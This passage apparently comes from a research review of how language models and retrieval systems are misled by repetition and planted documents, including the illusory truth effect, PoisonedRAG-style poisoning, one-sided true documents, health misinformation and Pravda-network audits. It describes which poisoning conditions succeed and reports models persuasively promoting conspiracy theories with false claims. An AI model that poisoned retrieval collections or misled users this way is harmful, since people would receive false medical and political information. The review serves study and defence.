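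GPT-4 gave up a similar share, 16%, under the most effective strategy in the four-turn test by Xu and colleagues, although the questions were different. GPT-5.5 had a far higher rate, 98%, after a single false sentence. But people taking the quiz knew that their partner's advice might be unhelpful, so the gap is weak evidence that the model is easier to mislead than a person.

Claude wrote about 70 words per question, and the human persuaders wrote 14. To see whether this explained Claude's advantage, Liu and colleagues estimated how much of the advantage each of several features of the text accounted for. When they analyzed all the features together, the only significant one was the use of maximizers, words of extreme certainty such as "completely" and "totally", which accounted for 1.4 percentage points of the advantage.

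The estimated effect through word count was larger, at 4.8 points, but its interval ran from −1.4 to 10.9. The study therefore doesn't show that length explains the advantage, though length could still explain more than half of it. Certainty doesn't convincingly explain the advantage either, because DeepSeek v3 used maximizers more often than Claude and was less persuasive, and in the 2026 experiments the AI used fewer maximizers than its human opponents.

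Claude's persuasiveness also declined by about one percentage point with each question, mainly because people became less willing to accept its wrong answers. After participants confidently rejected one, their agreement with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. They seem to have learned that Claude was unreliable, although people who reject a wrong answer may also be more sceptical in general.

### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

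In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They then had a model argue for or against it, and measured belief on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the average change towards the side the model was assigned.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
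|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate information | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |

When models were not instructed to be accurate, they were on average about as effective at promoting false theories as at refuting them. GPT-5.2, which is not in the table, mostly argued against the theory when instructed to promote it, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

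Telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it about two-thirds less persuasive when promoting the theories, partly because it refused to argue for them or argued against them in 15% of conversations. It remained somewhat persuasive by selecting and arranging mostly true claims to suggest a false conclusion. More false claims also didn't necessarily make a model more persuasive. Of the three later models, Claude had the largest effect, even though 41% of its claims in conversations promoting a theory were false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's.

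A second conversation that corrected the false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start (5.8 points less in the first study). Llama 3.3 70B likewise often dropped a prompted falsehood when challenged. But the participants started near the middle of the scale (an average belief of 55 in the first study), so these results show how people respond to evidence when they are unsure, rather than how easily they give up something they know.

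Like people, GPT-5 responded strongly to fabricated reports about news it had little chance of knowing, and much less to bare assertions. Neither people nor models can check most of what such a report contains. However, the number of distinct claims predicted persuasion in people better than the number of words did, whereas GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 responded more to paraphrases of one claim than to new details about it.

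### Familiar statements

Repetition can also sway people without any argument. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked students to rate the validity of plausible statements about subjects such as politics, sports and the arts. There were 60 statements, which few students were likely to know. The students gave ratings on three occasions, two weeks apart, and some statements appeared every time. Ratings rose for the repeated statements, whether true or false, and did not change for the others.

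Psychologists now call this the illusory truth effect. A 2010 meta-analysis by Alice Dechêne and colleagues confirmed it across the experiments done by then. Later work found that seeing a fake news headline just once made people judge it more accurate when they saw it again.

Lisa Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, found that repetition made statements seem truer even when they contradicted what people knew. However, people can rate a false statement as truer without coming to believe it. Someone who moves from "definitely false" to "probably false" shows the illusory truth effect but still correctly judges the statement false.

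The usual explanation for the illusory truth effect is fluency. People process a statement more easily the second time and take that ease as a sign of truth. Hasher and colleagues proposed instead that people use how often they have met a statement to judge whether it is true. A third possibility is that people remember the statement but forget where they met it, and so treat the earlier encounter as independent support.

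Ian Begg and colleagues tested the role of source memory in 1992 by telling people that some speakers were lying. People rated the liars' statements as less true than those of honest speakers, but truer than new statements. Remembering the source can therefore lower belief while familiarity raises it.

Fluency alone can't easily explain another result, from *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023). People rated a statement as truer if they had earlier rated how interesting, important or cheerful it was, but not if they had earlier rated its truth, although both groups had read the same words. The second group may have remembered their first rating and repeated it. Hasher's students also rated truth every time and still showed the effect, but they had two weeks to forget their earlier ratings.

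### The same test on a model

That study had 1,000 human participants, and the researchers simulated another 1,000 with text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model from OpenAI. They wrote 100 statements, such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches". Each participant used a scale from 1 to 6 to rate 32 of them for truth, interest, importance or sentiment, and then to rate a second set of 32, half of which they had already seen.

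Let $r$ be a statement's average rating when it is new, and $r'$ its average after an earlier encounter. The researchers fitted

$$r' = r + \text{offset} + \text{tilt} \times (r - 3.5).$$

The offset is the rise for a statement in the middle of the scale. A negative tilt means that statements that initially seemed false rise more than those that seemed true.

For truth, the offset was 0.26 in people and 0.54 in the model, and the tilts were −0.15 and −0.18. If people rated a statement 2 when it was new, earlier exposure would therefore raise its rating by about 0.49, but if they rated it 5, the rise would be only 0.04. In the model, the rises would be 0.81 and 0.27. Earlier exposure didn't significantly raise ratings of interest, importance or sentiment in people or the model, and it didn't raise truth ratings when statements had also been rated for truth the first time.

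The match is striking, but the model could read its earlier ratings. The second prompt repeated each statement along with the model's rating of it, in sentences such as "Earlier you rated the interest of…". A model that can see its previous truth rating can easily stay consistent with it, much as Gemma 3 12B rarely changed an answer that it could see. Griffin and colleagues also didn't establish what the model knew. The model rated "Spiders have exactly six legs" as definitely true, while people gave the statement an average rating of 2.

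### Truth or mere exposure

Newer models don't share one pattern. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, used the same 100 statements to test three open models and GPT-5-nano, a small model from OpenAI. Each run had two parts:

1. The model played a social media user who read five feeds of four posts each and could comment on a post, share it or ignore it. One statement appeared in every feed, and the other 15 posts appeared once each.
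2. With the feeds still in its context, the model rated four statements from 1 to 7. One was the repeated statement, and the other three were new.

The researchers collected 336,000 ratings of truth, importance, sentiment and interest. They included the last three to check for the mere exposure effect, in which people come to like or value something more simply because it is familiar. If repetition raises every rating by a similar amount, the model may have a general preference for familiar text, but if it raises truth ratings more than the others, the effect is at least partly specific to truth. The table shows the difference in ratings between repeated and new statements.

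| Rating | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | +0.98 | +1.01 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Importance | +0.61 | +1.18 | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| Sentiment | +0.70 | +0.38 | −0.32 | −0.08 |
| Interest | +0.08 | +0.53 | −0.11 | −0.26 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows a genuine illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose more than any others. They attribute Qwen's result to mere exposure, because its importance ratings rose even more than its truth ratings. Llama shows a small truth effect alongside lower ratings for everything else, and GPT-5-nano shows no significant effect on truth ratings.

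The models differ in degree, though these labels suggest they differ in kind. Gemma's ratings of importance and sentiment also rose by well over half a point, which did not happen in people. Subtracting the average change in the other three ratings is another way to isolate the change in truth ratings. This leaves 0.51 for Gemma, 0.31 for Qwen, 0.29 for Llama and 0.07 for GPT-5-nano. Qwen and Llama are almost the same by this measure, although the unadjusted truth ratings rose a lot for one and hardly at all for the other.

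As in people, the rise was largest for statements that had seemed false. The fitted line for Gemma raises a rating of 2 to about 3.6, but a rating of 6 only to 6.14. An average of 3.6 is still on the false side of the midpoint, so the rise wouldn't necessarily change a true-or-false answer.

The experiment compares five appearances with none, so it can't show how much the repeats added to the effect of the first appearance. Rating some of the posts that had appeared once would have shown this. The model's own comments also stayed in the context, and a model that had shared a post might rate it as truer to be consistent. The other posts in the feed also affected the ratings. Differences between feeds accounted for 25% of the variation, about as much as differences between the statements.

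Bouleimen and colleagues compare GPT-5-nano's result with the resilience of GPT-4o when Fastowski and Kasneci repeated a false sentence, but GPT-4o's accuracy in that test fell by 30 points after ten copies. A model can answer a trivia question by copying from the prompt, whereas rating a sentence's truth requires judging it, so a model could be vulnerable in one task and not the other.

### Memory and text that stays in view

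The analogy holds best as a description of behaviour. Some models, like people, rate a statement as truer if they have met it before, and the rise is larger if the statement had seemed doubtful. In both, adding more of the same usually has less and less effect. But the behaviour doesn't match completely. *Repeated Messages*, a summary of a 1979 experiment by Cacioppo and Petty, explains that moderate repetition gave people time to appreciate an argument, while heavy repetition bored or annoyed them and led them to argue back. In models, the effect of repetition mostly levelled off instead of reversing, though GPT-5-nano rated repeated posts as less interesting.

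The analogy with people does not explain the effect in models, because the two retain earlier statements differently. A person who meets a statement again after two weeks has only a memory of it or a feeling of familiarity, while a model has every copy word for word in its prompt. Griffin and colleagues decided against putting the two sets of ratings in separate prompts because nothing would have carried over from one to the other. They also considered training the model on the statements, which would have changed its weights, but thought this was more like asking people about facts they had learned at school.

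In people, the illusory truth effect is weaker when more time passes between the two encounters with a claim. Text in a model's context does not fade with time, although other text can compete with it.

Forgetting the source can't explain a model's errors either. A reminder might help a person who had forgotten the source, but the models in *Whose Facts Win?* could already see the source when they responded to a repeated table, so they needed to give the source more weight.

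Models could still have a counterpart to fluency. Repeating a sentence usually makes its words more predictable to a model, and experimenters can often measure this change. If predictability affects models the way ease of processing is supposed to affect people, the statements whose predictability increases most should also gain the most in truth ratings, even after controlling for their initial ratings. Neither Griffin and colleagues nor Bouleimen and colleagues tested this.

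## Retrieval systems and documents planted to mislead

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers put the false text into the prompt themselves. Someone who wants to mislead a retrieval system usually has to get a document through four stages instead. The system must add the document to its index, which is the collection it searches. It must then rank the document highly for the user's question and fit it into the limited context it gives the model. Finally, the model must accept the document's claim. The chance that the document changes an answer is the product of the chances at each stage:

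$$P(\text{misled}) = P(\text{indexed}) \cdot P(\text{ranked} \mid \text{indexed}) \cdot P(\text{included} \mid \text{ranked}) \cdot P(\text{followed} \mid \text{included}).$$

If an indexed document reaches the context for 30% of the relevant questions and the model follows it in 60% of those cases, it changes 18% of the answers. Experiments that place the document directly in the prompt measure only how often the model follows it.

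### Ranking and splitting

A typical retriever turns the question and each stored text into lists of numbers and ranks the texts by how closely their numbers match the question's. This ranking measures relevance and doesn't check whether a text is true. Detail can improve a document's match if it includes the terms people ask about, but unrelated detail can weaken it, because a single list of numbers represents the whole text. Identical copies get identical scores, so in a system that passes five texts to the model, five copies of one article could fill all five places.

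Length matters partly because many systems split documents before ranking them. In one experiment, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, 2025) cut health documents into 512-word windows, each starting 256 words after the one before, and gave the ten highest-ranked windows to GPT-4.1. A 400-word article makes one window and a 2,400-word page makes nine. The long page could take up most of the context, and the overlap would repeat most of its sentences in a second window.

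A false claim made once, deep inside a long page, reaches the model only if the window containing it ranks highly, whereas a short article keeps the claim and its support together. Splitting a page into windows can also separate a claim from its correction. If a fact-checking page quotes a rumour at the top and refutes it 600 words later, the model might receive only the rumour. This follows from how splitting works, but Amirshahi and colleagues didn't compare long and short versions of the same document, so the size of these effects is unknown.

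### Five texts among millions

Research on planted documents largely starts from *PoisonedRAG* (2024). Its attack added five false texts for each targeted question to a collection of 2,681,468 others, and the system gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of those questions. The size of the collection therefore offered almost no protection.

The share of planted texts among those retrieved matters much more. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), attacks like this one work only when the planted texts retrieved for a question outnumber the retrieved texts with the correct answer. This fits the experiments with conflicting tables, in which a second copy was enough to change a model's choice. The 97% therefore reflects both how well the planted texts ranked and how readily the models followed them.

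### Strict and soft trust

The system's instructions affect how much a model relies on a document in its context. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, tested this on 15 systems. They took a passage that supported the correct answer to a question and edited one statement to support a specific wrong answer. A strict instruction told the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken, while a soft one allowed it to override them with its own knowledge.

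The misleading rate is the share of questions on which a model switched to the wrong answer, counting only questions it had answered correctly without documents. The table gives averages for trivia questions and for questions from the US medical licensing exam.

| Systems | Trivia, strict | Trivia, soft | Medical, strict | Medical, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models used through an API, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 9.8% | 24.0% | 11.1% |
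| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 37.0% | 24.5% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| Four agents trained to use search | 48.0% | 37.6% | 49.9% | 40.1% |

Across three sets of general questions, the strict instruction raised the rate by an average of 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points. The search agents were the easiest to mislead and responded least to the change in instruction. Training a model to use search results may teach it to trust them, but training is not the only difference between these agents and the other systems.

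Even under the strict instruction, GPT-5.6 gave the wrong trivia answer only about 20% of the time, whereas in Jeripity Venkata's tests GPT-5.5 almost always followed a single bare sentence. This may be because the edited passages, like those made by entity substitution, kept details pointing to the correct answer.

The false answer was most effective near the end of the passage. Under the strict instruction, the average misleading rate on trivia was 37.0% there, compared with 31.4% near the beginning and 30.3% in the middle. A closer check on 300 questions confirmed that the end was the most effective position under the strict instruction, but did not confirm the difference between the beginning and the middle.

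### Health questions

A model that repeats bad medical advice from a document could harm someone. Amirshahi and colleagues tested six models on 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments and 27 about other treatments, such as whether duct tape removes warts. They gave each model one document at a time. Some documents were real web pages that experts had judged helpful or harmful, and others were misleading texts that a language model had written for an earlier study. The table shows the percentage of replies that took the correct position when the user asked a neutral question.

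| Document supplied | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, general health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 81.6 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| Helpful page | 98.2 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 94.8 |
| Harmful page | 37.7 | 43.4 | 70.3 | 80.2 |
| Harmful page, paraphrased | 62.9 | 57.7 | 83.4 | 85.5 |
| Helpful page with its facts reversed | 34.5 | 37.1 | 78.8 | 82.9 |
| Text written from scratch for the wrong answer | 4.4 | 2.6 | 19.2 | 31.1 |

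Texts written from scratch misled the models far more than altered pages did, as coherent counter-passages did in the experiments by Xie and colleagues. Amirshahi and colleagues attribute this to the texts' fluency and broad coverage of the topic. They suggest that paraphrases are less convincing because they inherit the original page's weaknesses, but this can't explain why the original pages misled the models more than the paraphrases did. The model that wrote the paraphrases may have softened the false claims.

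All six models also resisted falsehoods about COVID-19 much better than those in the other set. Four of them may have known more about COVID-19, since they scored 9 to 29 points higher on those questions without documents. But GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 did about equally well on both sets without documents. The researchers suggest that developers trained their models more carefully on COVID-19 because there was so much public misinformation about it. The amount of accurate text about COVID-19 could have the same effect, just as models are harder to mislead about famous subjects.

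*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) used longer material. Each of its 920 cases pairs a yes-or-no health question with two real web documents that contradict each other. The documents average 2,347 words each. Prompts that included documents also included an instruction to answer from them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No document | Correct one | Incorrect one | Correct, then incorrect | Incorrect, then correct |
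|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3 | 76.7 | 54.7 | 66.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |

A model that always answered "no" would be right in 73.5% of cases and score almost as well as GPT-4o did without documents. The correct document lowered the scores of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that these small models struggled with long pages even when the content was correct. Meditron3-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with further medical training, was better at both using correct documents and resisting incorrect ones.

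An accurate document largely protected GPT-4o from an inaccurate one, more so when the accurate one came first. By contrast, Amirshahi and colleagues found that order hardly affected GPT-4.1 when they paired a helpful document with a misleading one.

The most extreme test is in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, in which Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) altered reports of real clinical trials. They replaced the treatment with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a poison such as mustard gas. They then asked nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether patients did better with the treatment than with the alternative, and allowed "uncertain" as an answer.

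When a false treatment replaced the real one in trial reports, the models mostly drew the same conclusions as they had about the real treatment. Even when the prompt urged scepticism, the swap raised the average rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points in every model. In a case study of Qwen2.5-7B, a probe classified "toaster" as a medical treatment after about six mentions in the altered reports. The same number of mentions in random sentences from trial reports didn't have this effect, so the change depended on what the text claimed about the toaster as well as on repetition.

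Following the documents is sometimes defensible, because the questions asked what followed from "these studies", and a model can answer that correctly without endorsing the claim that toasters cure disease. It is harder to defend when the prompt asks for scepticism and the treatment is a poison. In the two small models tested, it helped only slightly to have the model first answer from its own knowledge or to add another model's warnings about implausible evidence.

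### True documents, tilted answers

A planted document doesn't have to contain anything false. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a system that searched about 52,000 documents, using 210 questions on 42 controversial topics. For each topic, they added up to seven documents that all argued for the same side. Two people checked 252 of the 588 documents written for the study and, after reviewing doubtful cases, judged that all 252 contained verifiable claims supported by their sources.

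A second model classed each answer as for (+1), neutral (0) or against (−1), and the stance score is the average. With Claude Opus 4.8 writing the answers, the score was +0.043 before any documents were planted. When planted documents made up an average of 6.4% of the documents arguing about each topic, the score was +0.115 if they argued for and −0.129 if they argued against. At 18.9%, the scores were +0.373 and −0.325. A score of +0.373 means that the share of answers in favour was 37 percentage points higher than the share against.

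The retriever selected planted documents more often than their share of the collection would predict. When they made up 18.9% of the documents, they filled an average of 1.7 of the five places in the context (35%) if they argued for a position and 1.4 (28%) if they argued against it. Another language model had written them, and they may have matched the questions better than the older documents did.

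A defence that checks facts would let all of these documents through, because they mislead by leaving facts out. Someone who collects only arguments for one side will find some whether or not that side is right. The collection therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and by Bayes' theorem it should barely change a reader's beliefs. A reader who mistakes it for a fair sample will give it much more weight than it deserves. To catch this, a checker would have to compare the retrieved documents with the wider evidence, which is much harder than verifying individual sentences.

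These were questions of opinion, so the documents did not override a stored fact. But the same method might work on factual questions, since GPT-4o could promote conspiracy theories to people even when told to use only accurate information.

### False articles and public chatbots

People have already tried to plant false documents on a large scale. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that, according to The Decoder, aims to flood the internet with disinformation. In March 2025, NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. That August, it asked ten chatbots whether the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Six, including Claude, Copilot and Perplexity, repeated the fabricated story as fact.

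Later audits found similar rates on other topics. In NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), 11 chatbots repeated false claims in the news more than 28% of the time. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested ten pro-China claims and found that chatbots repeated them 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. They attribute the gap to the sources and systems that chatbots rely on in each language. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that web access had made chatbots more accurate on some questions but had also led them to spread more falsehoods.

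In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) dispute the scale of the problem. They criticize the March 2025 audit for using obscure prompts, for not publishing all of them, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, repeating each several times. Of 416 replies, 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on the claim.

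Nearly all the citations came in answers to very specific questions that closely matched Pravda stories. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame data voids, subjects that reliable sources hardly cover, rather than deliberate manipulation. Both explanations can be true, because a planted article ranks most easily where it has no competition. The 5% comes from only 13 questions, so it is no better as a general estimate than NewsGuard's 33%.

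A later test by NPR and NewsGuard, reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), had more favourable results. Researchers asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions based on 15 recent false stories. Half the questions were worded as if the story were true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and they left a false story completely unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the ordinary results.

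None of these audits established what the chatbots knew beforehand. Many of the stories were too recent to have been in the models' training data, so there was often no stored fact for a false answer to replace. A model can be very easy to mislead in that situation. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, cite a journalist who put an invented claim on a personal web page and saw AI assistants repeat it as fact within a day.

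### Defences at each stage

A defence that makes a model harder to mislead can also make it harder to correct. Suppose a model learned in training that Argentina holds the men's World Cup, and a new article correctly reports that Spain won it in 2026. Each defence could fail differently in this case.

| Defence | Stage it protects | How it could block the correct article |
|---|---|---|
| Curated sources | Indexing | The collection may not include the article yet |
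| Removal of near-duplicates | Ranking | Separate reports of Spain's win may look like copies, leaving one against many older texts |
| Retrieval of dissenting documents | Filling the context | The system may add old articles that name Argentina |
| Permission to overrule documents | Acceptance | The model may keep its old answer |

Einarsson and colleagues measured the first trade-off in an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once using about 670 expert-written articles and once using the open web. Reviewers objected to at least one source in 35% of the web answers they read and 6% of the curated ones, but the only objection they could raise to a curated article was that it was out of date. The web answers addressed the question 91.5% of the time, but the curated ones did so only 48.5% of the time because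 the collection had not been updated since 2013. When the collection lacked the information, the answer usually stated this.

Listing trusted websites in the prompt is a weaker form of curation, and it raised the share of citations to those sites only from 12% to 21%. Readers also couldn't have told from the writing which answers used suspect sources, since those answers addressed the question and avoided making things up about as often as the others.

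Near-duplicate removal limits how many places one text can fill. Yang and colleagues tested a related method, maximal marginal relevance, which picks documents one at a time and penalizes similarity to those already chosen. Here $q$ is the question, $S$ is the set chosen so far, and the next document is the one with the highest

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Sim}(d, q) - \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{d' \in S}\text{Sim}(d, d').$$

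A document with a relevance of 0.8 that exactly copies one already chosen scores 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. A document with a relevance of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.5 to the chosen one scores 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05, so the system picks it over the copy. Other defences, such as GRADA, instead promote documents that resemble many others and demote isolated ones. This may filter out a lone planted text, but it could also favour a large batch of similar false articles over the first accurate report of a change.

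Yang and colleagues compared this method with retrieving a fixed quota of two documents for a position, two against it and one neutral. They also tested adding a warning to the prompt that the evidence might be one-sided and that a longer document does not deserve more weight. The table shows the stance scores at the 18.9% level. A score of 0 is balanced.

| How the system chose five documents | Planted in favour | Planted against |
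|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Highest-ranked, with the warning | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| At random from the top 20 | +0.330 | −0.234 |
| Penalizing similar content | +0.197 | −0.148 |
| Quota for each side | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Quota, with the warning | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The quota reduced the tilt more than the warning did, and the two worked best together. Penalizing similarity let in slightly fewer planted documents than the quota but left a larger tilt, because documents can differ in wording and still argue for the same side. When the planted documents argued in favour, the difference between these two methods was within sampling error. The classifier behind the quota read at most 256 tokens of each document, so it could miss a position that a long document states late.

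When no documents had been planted, the quota did no clear harm, and the answers covered more of the arguments. But all the questions were contested. On a settled question, a quota would make the system search for two documents supporting the wrong side. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, a single passage supporting ChatGPT's stored answer made the model much more likely to keep it. If that answer is out of date, a dissenting document that supports it could likewise keep the model from accepting the correction.

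Instructions about trust are the easiest defence to apply, and work at the same stage as warnings about intent and training that teaches a model to discount repetition. Zhou and colleagues tested separately for drawbacks, using two 8-billion-parameter models and 500 questions. The strict instruction made the models adopt false answers 14.0 and 9.7 percentage points more often than the soft one, and did not clearly help them use accurate documents to correct answers they had got wrong. The soft instruction therefore seems to have little downside, but a model may be harder to correct when its answer is outdated than when it is simply mistaken.

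The better instruction depends on how often the documents are right when they contradict the model. Let $p$ be that share, $g$ the gain in correct answers from strict trust when the document is right, and $h$ the loss when it is wrong. Strict trust is better only if

$$p\,g > (1-p)\,h.$$

If $h$ is 12 points and $g$ is 3, documents would have to be right in more than 80% of conflicts. A well-kept news archive might meet that standard when the model's knowledge is a year old, but a search on a subject that only propagandists have written about would not.
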